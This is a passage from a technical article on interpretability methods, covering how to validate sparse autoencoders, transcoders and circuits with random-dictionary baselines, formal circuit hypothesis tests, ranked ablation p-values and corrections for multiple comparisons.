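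SAEs with fully fixed decoders are a better test of what random directions can do, and they scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. Random directions improved on that score by roughly a third to a half as much as trained directions did. Training helps, but a successful edit alone is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features.

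Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

The SAE experiments did not include transcoders, so the same gaps may not appear in attribution graphs. A fair comparison of trained and frozen transcoders would also need to match them for reconstruction quality. At the same sparsity, one type of trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, while its fully frozen counterpart explained 58%. A graph from the frozen dictionary would put much more of the computation in error nodes and could do worse for that reason alone.

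### A second replacement model

Graphs from a CLT and a PLT can give different accounts of the same behaviour, as they did for the MIT license. Researchers can then choose interventions for which the two graphs predict different results, since a result that both predict can't favour either one. If both graphs give the same account, that account is less likely to be an artefact of cross-layer writing. The graphs could still share an error, because both transcoders are trained to be sparse, usually on similar text.

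Even a second dictionary of the same kind can be useful if it is trained from a different random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to initialization among the known weaknesses of SAEs. The two dictionaries may divide up the computation differently, so the comparison should be between their predictions for the output, not whether both contain the same feature.

### Formal tests of whole circuits

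Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for the older kind of circuit, made of attention heads and whole MLPs. Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should carry no information about the full model's performance.
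- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from them.

They applied the tests to two circuits that a compiler had built into small networks and four that researchers had found in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
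|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Despite these failures, removing any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the documentation circuit no longer did significantly more damage. The result can therefore depend on where the random circuits come from. The year circuit could lose about half of its edges without becoming less faithful, and the Mary-and-John circuit could lose about a fifth.

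A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless there is enough evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on 75% of prompts, well outside the 40% to 60% range Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues allowed. With 20 prompts, a test at the usual 5% level would still pass the circuit about 77% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real failures.

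### Ranking a feature among its controls

Their comparison with random circuits is easy to adapt to a single feature. Researchers ablate the tested feature and $K$ matched controls, then count the number $b$ of controls whose effect is at least as large. If the tested feature were just another member of the control group, every rank would be equally likely, and the chance of ranking this high would be

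$$p = \frac{b + 1}{K + 1}$$

In the toy chain, the graph predicts that ablating A will lower X's logit by 1.2. Suppose the measured drop is 1.1, and 2 of 99 controls lower the logit by at least that much. The p-value counts A along with the controls, so it is 3/100, or 0.03.

A low p-value shows that A matters more than similar features, but not that it acts through B and C. To test the path, researchers can rank a different quantity, such as the part of C's fall that direct edges don't explain. They should also report the size of the effect, because a drop of 0.1 could rank above all 99 controls and still be far below the predicted 1.2.

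Finding enough controls may be difficult. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model averages 88 active features per token, or about five per layer. If the tested feature is one of the five, that leaves only four controls at the same layer and token, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.2.

Testing the same kind of claim on several prompts gets around this limit. Suppose researchers take 12 prompts, use the graphs to choose a different feature for each, and compare its effect with those of four controls. By chance, the chosen feature should have the largest effect on about one prompt in five. If it does so on 7 of the 12, the combined p-value is about 0.004. This calculation doesn't work if they test the same feature every time, because some features have large effects on almost any prompt. In that case, they should average each feature's effect over all the prompts and rank the averages once.

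### Many features and written predictions

Researchers who test 20 features at the 5% level should expect one to pass by chance even if none has a special role. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 for 20 features. A ranked test needs at least 399 controls per feature to reach that threshold, since its lowest possible p-value with 399 controls is 1/400. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues use this correction for edges. For the Mary-and-John and year circuits, they compared edges with 10,000 random ones.

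When so many controls aren't available, a single test of the whole graph may be better. For example, researchers could calculate how closely the predicted effects of all 20 features match the measured ones, then shuffle the predictions among the features many times to see how often a random assignment matches at least as closely. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it is one test, but it can't show which features passed.

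Corrections for multiple testing only work if researchers count every test they ran, including discarded choices of feature, strength and layer range. Writing the prediction down before the run makes those choices visible. For the toy chain, the prediction could be that ablating A will lower X's logit by 0.8 to 1.6, and that fewer than 5 of 99 controls will lower it as much. A drop of 0.3 would contradict this prediction even if it were larger than the drop from every control.

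The steering results show how much such choices can affect a conclusion. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues' SAE score was 0.293 without a filter, then 0.325, 0.373, 0.338 and 0.546 as they raised the output-score threshold, so the headline improvement depends on the strictest of the four thresholds. Jørgensen and Hansen separated tuning from testing more carefully. They tuned their method on one layer and seven Stack Exchange sites, then also evaluated it on another layer and four other sites not used for tuning.
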